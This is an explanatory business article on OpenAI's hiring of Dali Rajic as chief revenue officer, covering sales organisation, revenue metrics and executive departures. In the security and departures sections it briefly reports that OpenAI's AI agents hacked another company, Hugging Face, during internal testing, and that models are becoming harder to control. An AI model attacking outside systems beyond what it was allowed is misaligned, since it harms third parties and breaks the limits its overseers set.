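# OpenAI's appointment of Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer

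## The appointment, the job and who held it before

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, named Dali Rajic as its chief revenue officer on 13 August 2026. A chief revenue officer is the executive responsible for a company's sales and the income from them. Rajic, 53, was previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google had bought earlier that year. He replaced Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace-messaging company Slack, who had held the post since December 2025. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several other senior executives left that summer.

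OpenAI (2026) announced that Rajic would lead its "global revenue organization" and build a "revenue operating system", which seems to mean a more systematic way of selling. It also announced a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build up the sales team. RPT recruits sales leaders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief*.

OpenAI gave no start date, but on Monday 24 August *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Rajic "starts this week". Dresser was to stay for a handover, working with the business team to support customers. *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (Axios, 2026) put the handover at a few weeks. Dresser said leaving was her own decision, but people who spoke to Fortune gave a different account, reported in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple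 mission* (Garfinkle, 2026).

A source told Forlini that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, made the decision to hire Rajic. Brockman had taken charge of the revenue organisation only in early July, after Fidji Simo, who ran much of the core business, stepped down for health reasons. Deccan Chronicle, in *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026), counted the hire among Brockman's first key appointments.

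### What the job covers

The chief revenue officer of a software company usually runs the sales team, the staff who look after customers once they have signed ("customer success"), and the planners who set sales targets and forecast income. The industry calls all of this work "go-to-market".

OpenAI's commercial staff under Dresser numbered roughly 1,200, by Forlini's count. Most of the growth to that size was recent. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC* that Aliisa Rosenthal found a couple of sales reps when she arrived as head of sales in June 2022, as the company's first commercial hire, and that her team passed 300 people before she left. Marelich's *Decoding OpenAI's GTM organization*, a recruiter's survey of LinkedIn profiles, classes 43% of the staff as account executives, who handle particular customers and close deals with them. That percentage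 is only a rough guide, because LinkedIn profiles are self-written and incomplete.

One source told Forlini that Dresser was "always on the road", meeting prospective clients much as a senior salesperson would, and OpenAI expects Rajic to travel often too. Under Dresser, the Americas team grouped its customers by industry, with groups for telecommunications, retail, consumer goods and manufacturing.

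OpenAI sells to these customers in two main ways, both of which it mentioned when announcing Dresser's appointment (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT for Work is a version of the chatbot for employees, and a company typically pays a fixed subscription per user. The API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to OpenAI's models. Its pricing is usage-based, meaning the customer pays for the amount of text the models read and write, with no fixed fee per user.

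A subscription for 1,000 employees brings in a known sum every month. An API contract may bring in very little until the customer has built something on top of the models and people have started to use it. After that, the bill can grow well past what anyone forecast, or shrink. A large part of the seller's revenue therefore depends on what happens after the contract is signed.

It is less clear how far Rajic's job extends beyond business customers. OpenAI also earns money from individuals' ChatGPT subscriptions and from advertising. Read literally, a "global revenue organization" could include both, but OpenAI listed no products under Rajic that would confirm or exclude either.

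Most of the evidence points to a narrower job. OpenAI defined Dresser's remit as revenue strategy "across enterprise and customer success", which leaves out consumers and advertisers. A January 2026 memo from Simo put advertising under Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer for applications, according to Goldman's summary of a report in The Information. Individual subscriptions hardly need a sales force, since people sign up and pay online. However, MediaPost, in *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026), read the appointment as a move toward performance and metrics, and tied it to the tracking tools that OpenAI offers advertisers. That argument concerns what advertisers want and does not establish whom the advertising staff report to.

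Dresser's job grew in April 2026, when she took on most of the duties of the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and kept her own title. OpenAI has not said whether Rajic inherited the larger job or the original one. No source makes clear whether Rajic also oversees consumer subscriptions and advertising. Rajic probably runs sales to businesses and other organisations, while other executives are responsible for the rest.

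### How OpenAI's business income is measured

Enterprise revenue, the income from businesses and other organisations, used to be a small part of OpenAI's total. The Information, in an interview whose revenue figures place it in 2024, reported that the vast majority of sales came from individuals paying for ChatGPT. By August 2026 the balance had shifted. Axios reported on 13 August that OpenAI expected enterprise customers to supply 50% of total revenue by the end of the year, and Forlini, citing CNBC, wrote on 24 August that enterprise revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, earlier than planned. These may be different milestones, because if advertising counts as a third category, enterprise revenue can exceed consumer revenue and still be less than half of the total.

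Reports on AI companies mostly give annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The simplest method multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve. *For OpenAI's chief revenue officer, research chops rather than 'big marketing efforts'* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an annualised figure of $12 billion, which by that method would mean $1 billion of sales in one month. Companies scale up different periods and count different things, so their figures are not always comparable.

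Annualising also makes small changes look large. Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July 2026 from the month before. A hypothetical company that earned $100 million from businesses in June and $132 million in July would report a rise in annualised revenue from $1.2 billion to nearly $1.6 billion, although it took in only $32 million more. The higher figure is fair if the extra usage continues, but if one big customer ran an unusually heavy job in July, the calculation has multiplied that job by twelve. Usage-based pricing makes this a greater concern than it would be for a company that relies on subscriptions.

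The Next Web reported that OpenAI had already filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, when it appointed Rajic. Before an IPO in the United States, a company files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the securities regulator, setting out its accounts and risks. It can file confidentially at first and publish later. OpenAI's offering was expected in 2027, according to *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026).

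### Who ran sales before

Garfinkle describes the chief revenue officer's post as having been "in flux" for years. The people who led OpenAI's sales, or a large part of them, before Rajic were these:

- Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer from about 2022 to April 2026. He oversaw the commercial side of the company for most of the period in which it had one. In April 2026 he moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, as Axios reported in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). He announced his departure from OpenAI two days before the company named Rajic.
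- Aliisa Rosenthal, head of sales from June 2022. She had left by the summer of 2025.
- Giancarlo Lionetti, chief commercial officer in about 2024. The Information called him OpenAI's "sales chief" and described his team's push to win larger and less technical customers, among them the vaccine maker Moderna and the retailer Lowe's.
- Ashley Kramer, at OpenAI from May 2025. She came from the software company GitLab, and Fortune called her chief revenue officer that September.
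- Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer from December 2025. OpenAI announced her appointment on the 9th of that month.
- Barret Zoph, head of the enterprise effort from January to June 2026. Zoph, a researcher, had co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He returned to OpenAI in mid-January and reported directly to Simo, according to Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). He left on 19 June, by the account in WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026).

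These people held overlapping jobs rather than one job in succession. Rosenthal and Lionetti overlapped, and both worked while Lightcap was chief operating officer. The overlap was greatest in early 2026, when three executives had some responsibility for business sales. Dresser was chief revenue officer. Simo's January memo put Zoph in charge of selling AI products to businesses. It also left Lightcap running the company's commercial functions, though he gave up product and engineering for enterprise customers.

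The responsibilities of Zoph, Lightcap and Dresser must have overlapped. Zoph may have mostly decided what to build for businesses while Lightcap and Dresser kept sales, but WinBuzzer says Zoph's role also touched contracts, pricing and customer complaints. Lightcap's move in April and Zoph's exit in June left only Dresser with a claim to this work, and OpenAI announced her replacement less than eight weeks after Zoph left. Because the three had shared the work, the credit or blame for OpenAI's business sales in the first half of 2026 does not belong to Dresser alone.

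Press reports differ on whether Dresser was the first to hold the title. The Associated Press, in *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025), said she was. But three months earlier, Goldman had called Kramer "OpenAI's chief revenue officer" in a report on her appearance at a Fortune conference. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave Kramer the same title in the speaker list for one of its events and said she oversaw "global go-to-market efforts". Organisers usually get such biographies from the speaker or the employer, so the title is unlikely to be one magazine's mistake. OpenAI did not call Dresser the first when it announced her appointment.

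So Kramer was using the title before Dresser arrived, and Rajic is at least the third person to hold it. The word "first" may still have some basis, because Dresser's job may have been larger than Kramer's. Stackforce's online profile *Ashley Kramer* describes her OpenAI job as "leading enterprise sales", which sounds like a smaller post than the company-wide one that OpenAI gave Dresser. That difference in size is a guess from a weak source, but the evidence that Kramer held the title is good.

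Eight months and four days passed between the announcement of Dresser's appointment on 9 December 2025 and the announcement of her replacement on 13 August 2026. The Next Web gave her tenure as eight months in its first report and as nine in *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce*, published later in August. The Stack wrote "less than nine months". Nine months works only if the figure is rounded up, or if the count runs to the end of the handover, for which OpenAI gave no end date. About eight months is the better figure for her time in charge before OpenAI named a replacement.

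## OpenAI's case: a more systematic sales organisation

OpenAI's case for the change starts from existing demand. When it announced the appointment, OpenAI said it reached more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses, twice as many businesses as a year earlier. Two weeks before the announcement, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees that annualised recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the second quarter's total, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. Friar was probably comparing the revenue added in each period, because a single month's revenue, once annualised, would exceed almost any quarter's total. Friar and board chair Bret Taylor attributed the growth to the GPT-5.6 models, the business agent ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex.

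OpenAI also said the next generation of models would change how people work and "how companies are built and run". If so, they will be harder to sell. A department head can buy a chatbot that drafts emails, but a bank that wants AI agents to process its loans will involve its lawyers, security staff, finance department and probably its chief executive, and the seller has to satisfy all of them. OpenAI did not say this explicitly, but it would explain why the company stressed Rajic's experience with both large enterprises and technical customers.

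Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Rajic would "turn what we've learned into repeatable execution". Ashley Kramer, who led sales before Dresser, had given an example of the same idea a year earlier. She told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI could "go from one bank to the other", using what it had learned at the first.

OpenAI's sales staff may not yet have worked this way. In a post about its internal tools, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its go-to-market team had tripled in less than a year while launching new products almost every week, and called the result a "structural challenge". Most sellers in such a team are new, and the products they sell keep changing. Many will still hit their targets because customers are keen to buy. But rising demand also hides mistakes, because few people look closely at a lost deal or a needless discount in a month when revenue grows by a fifth. OpenAI can therefore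 say without contradiction that its sales were growing fast and that its sales organisation needed an overhaul.

### What a "revenue operating system" could contain

OpenAI has not said what its "revenue operating system" will include. At a large software company, the phrase would usually cover shared definitions of deal stages, forecasts based on them, regular reporting, and a way to prove to each customer that the product pays for itself.

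The definitions matter because revenue forecasts depend on them. Sales teams sort their open deals (the "pipeline") into stages such as first meeting, technical trial and negotiation. Planners then forecast revenue by multiplying the value of the deals at each stage by the share of such deals that closed in the past.

Suppose a company has 100 deals worth $1 million each at the negotiation stage, split evenly between two regions. The first region labels a deal "negotiation" only after the customer has approved a budget, and it closes half of these deals. The second uses the label as soon as anyone mentions a price, and it closes a tenth. Together they close 30 deals, so the planners expect 30% of deals at this stage to close. Next quarter, the first region has 20 such deals and the second has 80. The planners again forecast $30 million. Each region closes the same share of its deals as before,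 but the company gets only $18 million, from ten deals in the first region and eight in the second.

Usage-based pricing requires another forecast. After a customer signs, the planners have to estimate when its software will go live and how heavily people will use it, which takes figures from engineers and customer-success staff as well as sellers. Dresser was already working on the problem. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser pushed hard for organisational change and tried to set up reliable, detailed reporting as part of it, which suggests that OpenAI lacked such reporting when she arrived.

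Proving the return is probably the hardest part. A company that pays $50 a month for each of 1,000 employees spends $600,000 a year. If the tool saves each employee an hour a week over 46 working weeks, and an hour of work costs the company $60, the company saves $2.76 million. That estimate depends on someone having measured how long the work took before the tool arrived, and on employees doing something useful with the spare hour. A seller who can show both can make a good case for renewal to the customer's finance chief.

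### How the hire came about

Brockman took over the revenue organisation in early July. At a roundtable that month he told reporters that the year before he had been "very focused" on computing capacity and on "model execution", according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. He said he had now turned to the "compute-powered economy", by which he seems to mean one where businesses rely on AI for most of their work. One of Axios's sources said he was meeting more customers and more teams across the company than ever before. Brockman hoped that a new group of leaders would help OpenAI overtake its rival Anthropic in sales to businesses.

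Josh Kushner, the founder of Thrive, one of OpenAI's main backers, introduced Rajic to the company, according to a person whose account 송 (2026) relayed in *오픈AI CRO 데니스 드레서 9개월 만에 퇴진, 와이즈 COO 라지치가 전격 영입*. Brockman then decided to hire Rajic. In August Brockman phoned Dresser and told her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. That is consistent with Garfinkle's report, based on a colleague's sources, that OpenAI let Dresser go to take the post in a different direction. It is hard to reconcile with Dresser's statement that leaving was her own decision.

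The announcement came about six weeks after Brockman took over, and recruiting Rajic must have taken some of that time. Brockman either made up his mind about Dresser quickly or had formed a view before he took charge of her organisation. The second is plausible because he was president throughout her tenure.

Brockman also sent staff a memo, which Bloomberg reported on. The most detailed account is 凤凰网's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026). In the memo, Brockman reported the 32% rise in business revenue and said OpenAI's total annualised revenue had grown by more than 20% in July. According to the summary, he also praised Rajic for building organisations centred on customers and metrics, and argued that a security background had become more valuable, but it is less clear whether those remarks came from the memo. OpenAI's public post praises Rajic in similar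 terms but omits the argument about security.

According to the Chinese account, OpenAI said the next phase would require a relentless focus on proving that every dollar a customer spends on AI has a measurable effect on its business. The published post does not include this statement, which was the most specific commitment in OpenAI's case. 송, citing Bloomberg, reports that the wording was in OpenAI's blog post but absent from the version that went online, so OpenAI may have cut it from a draft.

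### Chad Peets and RPT Partners

OpenAI called its arrangement with Chad Peets and RPT Partners a "strategic partnership". The Stack noted that RPT's website offers founders and boards advice on "sales strategy, marketing alignment, and go-to-market execution", while The Next Web described RPT as a recruiter. Both descriptions can be right, since recruiters of senior executives often advise on how to structure the teams they are hiring for.

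A company that wants a head of sales for Europe, for example, first agrees with the recruiter on what the person must have done before. The recruiter then approaches people who hold similar jobs elsewhere, most of whom are not looking to move. The recruiter interviews them, checks their records with former colleagues and helps to negotiate their pay. Much of the fee pays for the recruiter's knowledge of who is good and who might be persuaded to move.

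This could save a new sales chief months, because he will usually want to fill several senior posts at once. Rajic made his first major hire, Brian McCarthy of SpaceX, within a month of starting, according to *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026). It is not known whether RPT was involved. OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays RPT, how long the arrangement lasts or which posts it covers.

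OpenAI's sales staff has grown so fast that the company would need recruiters even if it liked the people it has, and it described the partnership as supporting "ongoing efforts". The Next Web therefore went a little too far in taking the partnership as a sign that OpenAI was unhappy with its sales organisation, reasoning that a satisfied company would not bring in people to rebuild it. Still, companies seldom name their recruiters when they announce a new executive, and OpenAI probably wanted readers to expect more senior hires.

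### Why a security background appealed

Rajic had spent the previous seven years at security companies, first Zscaler and then Wiz. Forlini reports that OpenAI wants to earn much more from the security market by selling businesses AI models that help prevent hacks and breaches. On 10 August, three days before it named Rajic, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its main security programme, into several access tiers.

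Tiers of this kind normally let the seller decide which customers may use a model's more dangerous abilities. A model that helps a company find and fix security flaws in its network could also help an attacker find them, so OpenAI has good reason to check who wants access. Its sales staff would then have to help vet customers as well as persuade them.

Security also worries customers who have no interest in Daybreak. In July, after one of OpenAI's models had hacked another firm, Brockman told a conference in New York that engineers did not always know everything their models could do (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*). A business considering connecting such a model to its own systems will want to know what stops the same thing from happening there. According to 凤凰网, Brockman argued that Rajic's experience mattered more because businesses were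 deciding how to adopt models with stronger hacking abilities while protecting themselves from the risks.

Rajic is better suited to selling Daybreak than to reassuring customers who fear OpenAI's own models. Selling Daybreak requires knowing how the heads of security at large companies buy, and he has sold to them for years. His contacts can get OpenAI a meeting with those customers, but reassuring them requires evidence that the models are under control, which has to come from researchers and engineers.

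OpenAI kept up the security push after Rajic started. On 3 September it gathered 300 security leaders at its headquarters, where Brockman was due to announce wider access to its tools for critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026). But the push had begun under Dresser. Kaylin Voss, who ran the Americas team, told Forlini in July that cybersecurity was already a big focus. So the security market helps explain why OpenAI chose Rajic over other candidates, but it does less to explain why the company replaced Dresser.

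### Which parts of the case outsiders can check

OpenAI publicly credited Dresser with building the team and laying the company's "commercial foundation". Axios reported that strategy, more than the industry's usual turnover, had driven that summer's executive changes. One anonymous source described the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

That remark is hard to apply to Dresser. The source named no one, and the group includes Fidji Simo, who stepped down because of illness. Axios itself had reported that Dresser helped OpenAI catch up with its competitors. She could still have underperformed if the products drove the growth, as Friar and Taylor told employees, and the sales staff captured less of the demand than they should have. But OpenAI has not published the figures that would show this, such as the share of deals it lost or how far off its forecasts were,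 so the charge remains the opinion of one unnamed person, who may have had an interest in defending the changes.

Much of the rest, including the mentions of discipline, an "inflection point" and a "world-class" team, would fit almost any new sales chief at a growing company. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had introduced Dresser as the person who would help more businesses put AI to work, and had called itself the "fastest-growing business platform in history", according to Business Chief's *Why Has OpenAI Hired Slack's CEO as Chief Revenue Officer?*

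OpenAI had also wanted more systematic selling before it appointed Rajic. Kramer had spoken of repeatable work in September 2025, and Dresser had tried to improve the reporting. CRN's *Channel Superstar Colleen Kapase Joins OpenAI To Lead ‘Epic’ Go-To-Market Model* quotes an April 2026 post in which Kapase, a new vice president for partnerships, wrote that OpenAI was building an "epic" sales, marketing and operations "machine". The problem is more likely to be real because people at OpenAI were describing it long before anyone needed to justify hiring Rajic. But OpenAI had already changed its sales chief once without solving it.

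The claim about demand is easier to test, and it mostly holds up. On 11 August, two days before the appointment, OpenAI published a study of how businesses use ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, points to the study's graph of how much text OpenAI's models produced for business customers. Output was almost flat from October to December 2025, then rose steeply from January until the data end in March. Together with the July revenue figures, this supports OpenAI's claim of strong demand, though the flat months show that growth can stall. The count of two million businesses is weaker evidence, because OpenAI did not say how large a business must be, or how much it must spend, to be included.

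Better forecasting should eventually bring OpenAI's predictions closer to its actual results. Outsiders will be able to see this only if OpenAI goes public and publishes its forecasts, and even then only for the company as a whole.

The same study offers little proof that customers get a return from ChatGPT. After controlling for other factors, its researchers found no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used ChatGPT. But the revenue figures date from before the employees began using it. They can help to show what kinds of company became heavy users, but not what happened to revenue afterwards, so the result is not evidence that AI fails to produce a return. Three of the study's five authors worked for OpenAI and it paid the other two, who were academics, so the company had every opportunity to investigate returns, the question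 its customers care about most. Comparing customers before and after they adopted ChatGPT with similar companies that had not yet done so would provide much stronger evidence, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone to do this.

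## The critics' case: too much turnover at the top

The opposing view is that OpenAI changes its leaders too often and that replacing Dresser made this worse. No single critic has made the whole argument, which combines comments from employees who spoke to Fortune anonymously, journalists' counts of the departures, and research on companies that replace their sales chiefs.

In March 2026, Kaylin Voss ran OpenAI's sales in the Americas and Dresser ran sales worldwide, while Lightcap, Zoph and Simo also had some responsibility for business customers. By 21 August, Voss had resigned, Zoph had left, Dresser and Lightcap had announced that they were leaving, and Simo was a part-time adviser. A large American company with a complaint about a contract it signed in March would have struggled to find a senior executive who remembered the deal.

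That can cost money, because some of a seller's promises are never written into the contract. A sales leader might offer engineers to help with a difficult launch, or hint at a better price on renewal, and a successor may know nothing about it. Usage-based pricing increases the risk. A customer that hasn't committed to a minimum spend can move work to Anthropic's models within days, which immediately reduces OpenAI's revenue.

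Business customers were also becoming more careful with money. Finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders on 14 August that they had turned to "cost per unit of intelligence", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. In other words, companies had stopped letting staff run up open-ended AI bills without showing results. Customers who are watching their spending this way want to talk to someone who already knows their business.

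Turnover at the top affects staff too. Current and former members of the revenue organisation told Forlini that several years of constant change had been exhausting to keep up with. A new sales chief can redraw territories, reset targets and change the rules for commission, which often makes up a large part of a seller's pay. Voss had been grouping customers by industry, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep that structure under Rajic. If it does not, sellers who spent the spring learning how telecommunications companies buy may have to start again with another industry, such as banking.

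The evidence that the leadership changes exhausted staff is better than the evidence that they damaged customer relationships. Several employees described the exhaustion, though anonymously. No customer has publicly blamed the changes for a lost deal or a bad experience, and business revenue was rising quickly when the changes happened.

### The departures of 2026

The main changes, with the reasons that OpenAI or the executives gave, were these:

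- 3 April: Brad Lightcap gave up the post of chief operating officer to run special projects, and two other executives went on leave for their health, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). One was Fidji Simo. The other was Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, who was stepping down to recover from breast cancer, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 17 April: Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who by then ran the OpenAI for Science project, announced his exit on the same day as Bill Peebles, who led the video app Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) covered both. Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications, left too. OpenAI was closing Sora, and a spokesperson told reporters that the science project's work would move into the teams that build models and products,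 according to Quartz (2026).
- 19 June: Barret Zoph left the enterprise effort after five months. WinBuzzer found no public reason.
- 9 July: Simo exchanged her full-time job for a part-time advisory role. She said recovery from a chronic illness would take much longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).
- July: Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, all left, by the account in The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*. OpenAI did not announce Bakalar's exit, and the Financial Times revealed it on 10 August.
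- 11 August: Lightcap said he was leaving to "start something new". He did not name the venture, but said it involved things the world would need to get right as AI advanced, according to Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*.
- 13 August: OpenAI announced that Dresser would leave "to pursue other opportunities".
- 21 August: news broke that Voss had resigned after five months, in The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. She was returning to Salesforce, Slack's parent company, where she had worked with Dresser. She gave no public reason.

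Some of these reasons are easy to believe. Simo had disclosed her diagnosis the year before, when she had no departure to explain. OpenAI did shut down Sora, so the head of Sora no longer had a product to run.

Lightcap's reason for leaving is vaguer, and The Next Web argued that executives do not usually leave just before a share sale without a better one. But OpenAI had closed a $7 billion purchase of employees' shares the day before his announcement. Two former employees told Forlini that many people made around $10 million from it, including some outside the leadership. Forlini thought Lightcap had probably made a lot of money too. If so, he had less reason to wait for the share sale.

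The exits are also connected, rather than separate signs of trouble, because Simo's poor health helped to start them. According to Hinchliffe's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026), two-thirds of the organisation reported up to Simo when she worked full time. Her illness led Brockman to take over sales. He then replaced Dresser, and Voss left a week later. A critic could reply that a company with a billion users should be able to lose one executive to illness without also losing most of its sales leadership.

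How far Dresser's exit contributed to Voss's is uncertain. Forlini wrote that Dresser's departure had "led to more turnover", which is plausible given the timing and their shared history at Salesforce, though neither woman has said so. The Next Web went further, reporting in its headline that OpenAI had lost "a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce", but the article offers no evidence that Dresser was going back there.

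### Ten exits or five

The Next Web called Dresser the tenth senior executive to leave since April. Two days earlier it had called Lightcap the ninth, but it named nine people who left before him: Weil, Peebles, Narayanan, Rouch, Zoph, Simo, Heidecke, Bakalar and Achiam. That would make Lightcap the tenth and Dresser the eleventh. The Next Web may have miscounted, or it may have left out Simo, who stayed on as an adviser, or Rouch, whom it described as having "stepped back".

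Forlini counted Rajic's appointment as the fifth "C-suite shakeup" in a year. The C-suite is the group of executives with "chief" in their titles, so this count leaves out people such as Peebles and Heidecke. Forlini did not list the five, but they could be Dresser's appointment in December 2025, Lightcap's move in April, the exits of Rouch and Simo, and Dresser's replacement by Rajic. This count does not conflict with The Next Web's, which covered senior people who left over about four months rather than changes in the top jobs over a year.

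Neither number measures disruption in sales well. Weil and Peebles ran projects that OpenAI was closing or absorbing. The exits a business customer might notice are those of Narayanan, Zoph, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser and Voss. Six such exits between mid-April and late August is a lot, and that figure supports the critics' case better than ten does.

Heidecke's exit may matter to customers as well, although he did not work in sales. He left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led safety teams, also left in July, and the teams that oversee the safety of OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation, according to a Wired report that Axios summarised. The departures left fewer senior people who could give customers evidence that those models were under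 control.

Hinchliffe also pointed out that Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser were among the experienced executives, many of them women, whom OpenAI hired as it built up its business side. About two years after that hiring began, only Friar was still in her original role. Hinchliffe acknowledged that two of the three exits were for health reasons outside OpenAI's control, but said the successors were all men. That is not quite right, because by Hinchliffe's own account Friar took over some of Simo's duties. Three people are also too few to show that OpenAI treats women differently, and Lightcap, Zoph and several other men left in the same months.

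### How Dresser's job ended

Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that leaving had been a "difficult decision" and that she would go within weeks "to pursue other opportunities", Axios reported. She did not say what they were. OpenAI also said that she was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and the shared phrase suggests that the two sides agreed on the wording. Outlook Business quoted more of her post, in which she called the chance to work with the technology "nothing short of incredible" and promised to cheer the team on.

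The competing account comes from anonymous sources. Garfinkle wrote on 26 August that Forlini's sources "suggest OpenAI decided to let her go". Forlini did not make that claim in her own profile of Rajic, published two days earlier, and wrote only that the short tenure had left many people wondering what happened. She may not yet have been sure enough to print it. The Information's separate account of Brockman's phone call to Dresser is more specific, but the same people may have talked to both outlets, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

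The circumstances mostly favour the anonymous version. OpenAI named Rajic on the day it announced Dresser's exit, and companies rarely recruit a senior executive in a few days. Either Dresser had given notice well before, or OpenAI was looking for her successor while she was still in the job. However, OpenAI had recently made her a public face of the company. She was the main presenter at an event on business use of AI, where she interviewed chief executive Sam Altman on stage. If OpenAI had already been planning to remove her, it would probably have picked someone else, although Brockman, who made the change, had only just taken charge of her organisation.

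Both accounts may be partly true. Companies often let a senior executive resign once they have decided on a replacement, because it spares both sides embarrassment. The executive can then truthfully say he or she decided to leave. OpenAI probably ended Dresser's time in the job and let her announce the exit as her own choice, though this is an inference from unnamed sources and the timing.

### Whether her results explain it

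If OpenAI did remove Dresser, missed revenue targets are a poor explanation. On 8 April, Dresser (2026) wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that enterprise customers supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Friar told shareholders on 14 August that enterprise revenue, about 40% of the total at the start of the year, had already overtaken consumer revenue, months ahead of Dresser's forecast.

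Advertising barely changes this, even if OpenAI counts it separately. Ad revenue was approaching $1 billion a year, less than 2.5% of the total. So if enterprise revenue was larger than consumer revenue, it was at least 48.7% of OpenAI's revenue, and probably slightly more than half.

Total revenue was growing quickly as well. In April The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* gave an annualised figure of $25 billion, which probably dated from about February. By mid-August the figure was above $40 billion, roughly double that of the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. (The Next Web wrote that revenue had doubled in a year, but that fits badly with the $12 billion that Fortune quoted in 2025.)

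These figures allow a rough estimate of how enterprise revenue grew. The last column and the entire June row are calculated. The June figures are worked backwards from July's reported growth of 20% in total revenue and 32% in business revenue. The estimate assumes that the $40 billion figure is for July.

| Period in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Enterprise share | Enterprise annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
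| Start of year | about $20 billion | about 40% | about $8 billion |
| February to April | about $25 billion | just over 40% | just over $10 billion |
| June | about $33 billion | about 45% | about $15 billion |
| July | about $40 billion | about 50% | about $20 billion |

On this estimate, enterprise revenue grew about two and a half times in seven months and accounted for about $12 billion of the $20 billion increase in total revenue. That is an excellent record for any head of sales. However, about $5 billion of the $12 billion came in July alone, and enterprise revenue probably did not pass consumer revenue until that month. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work in July, and Brockman took over the revenue organisation. A sceptic of Dresser's contribution could point out that the enterprise share rose by only about five percentage points in the six months before July.

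Even without July, enterprise revenue nearly doubled in half a year and was on course to meet the target of matching consumer revenue by December. OpenAI would therefore need a reason other than enterprise sales to replace her.

Anthropic may be that reason. OpenAI hired Dresser while the two companies were competing hard for business customers, and Anthropic said in May that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, a level OpenAI still had not reached in August. Bloomberg cautioned that the companies may measure annualised revenue differently, but The Next Web also reported that Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's for the first time in the latest quarter. So Dresser could beat OpenAI's own forecast and still disappoint a president who wanted to be first. It is less clear whether a better sales chief could have closed that gap, since customers also choose based on the quality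 of each company's models.

OpenAI also asked Dresser to fill in for both Lightcap and Simo when Lightcap changed roles and Simo went on leave in April, according to Axios. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser worked around the clock and sometimes called a colleague late at night on weekends for a long chat. This may show dedication, or it may be a sign that she had too much to do and delegated too little. OpenAI gave her the extra work soon after she arrived and replaced her about four months later.

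The critics have a reasonable answer to OpenAI's better argument, which concerns the quality of the sales organisation. Dresser was already working on better reporting. In her April note she described an AI agent that researched potential customers who had contacted OpenAI, scored them, emailed the promising ones and updated the sales records. She also wrote that she had just finished her first 90 days, which puts her start in early January. That gave her about seven months to change an organisation of some 1,200 people, and she was covering for other executives for more than half of that time.

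Reporting of this kind takes time to become useful because a large deal can take six months or more to close. Rajic can use the records Dresser collected if he keeps her definitions of the deal stages. If he replaces them, planners will have to wait several more quarters for comparable data, and a change meant to make sales more predictable could make them harder to predict for a while.

### How unusual the turnover is

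OpenAI acknowledged to Forlini that it had made many leadership changes, but said the number was similar to that at other fast-growing companies. A spokesperson added that the company was confident in its strong bench of senior leaders, although Voss, one of its most senior sales executives, had just resigned.

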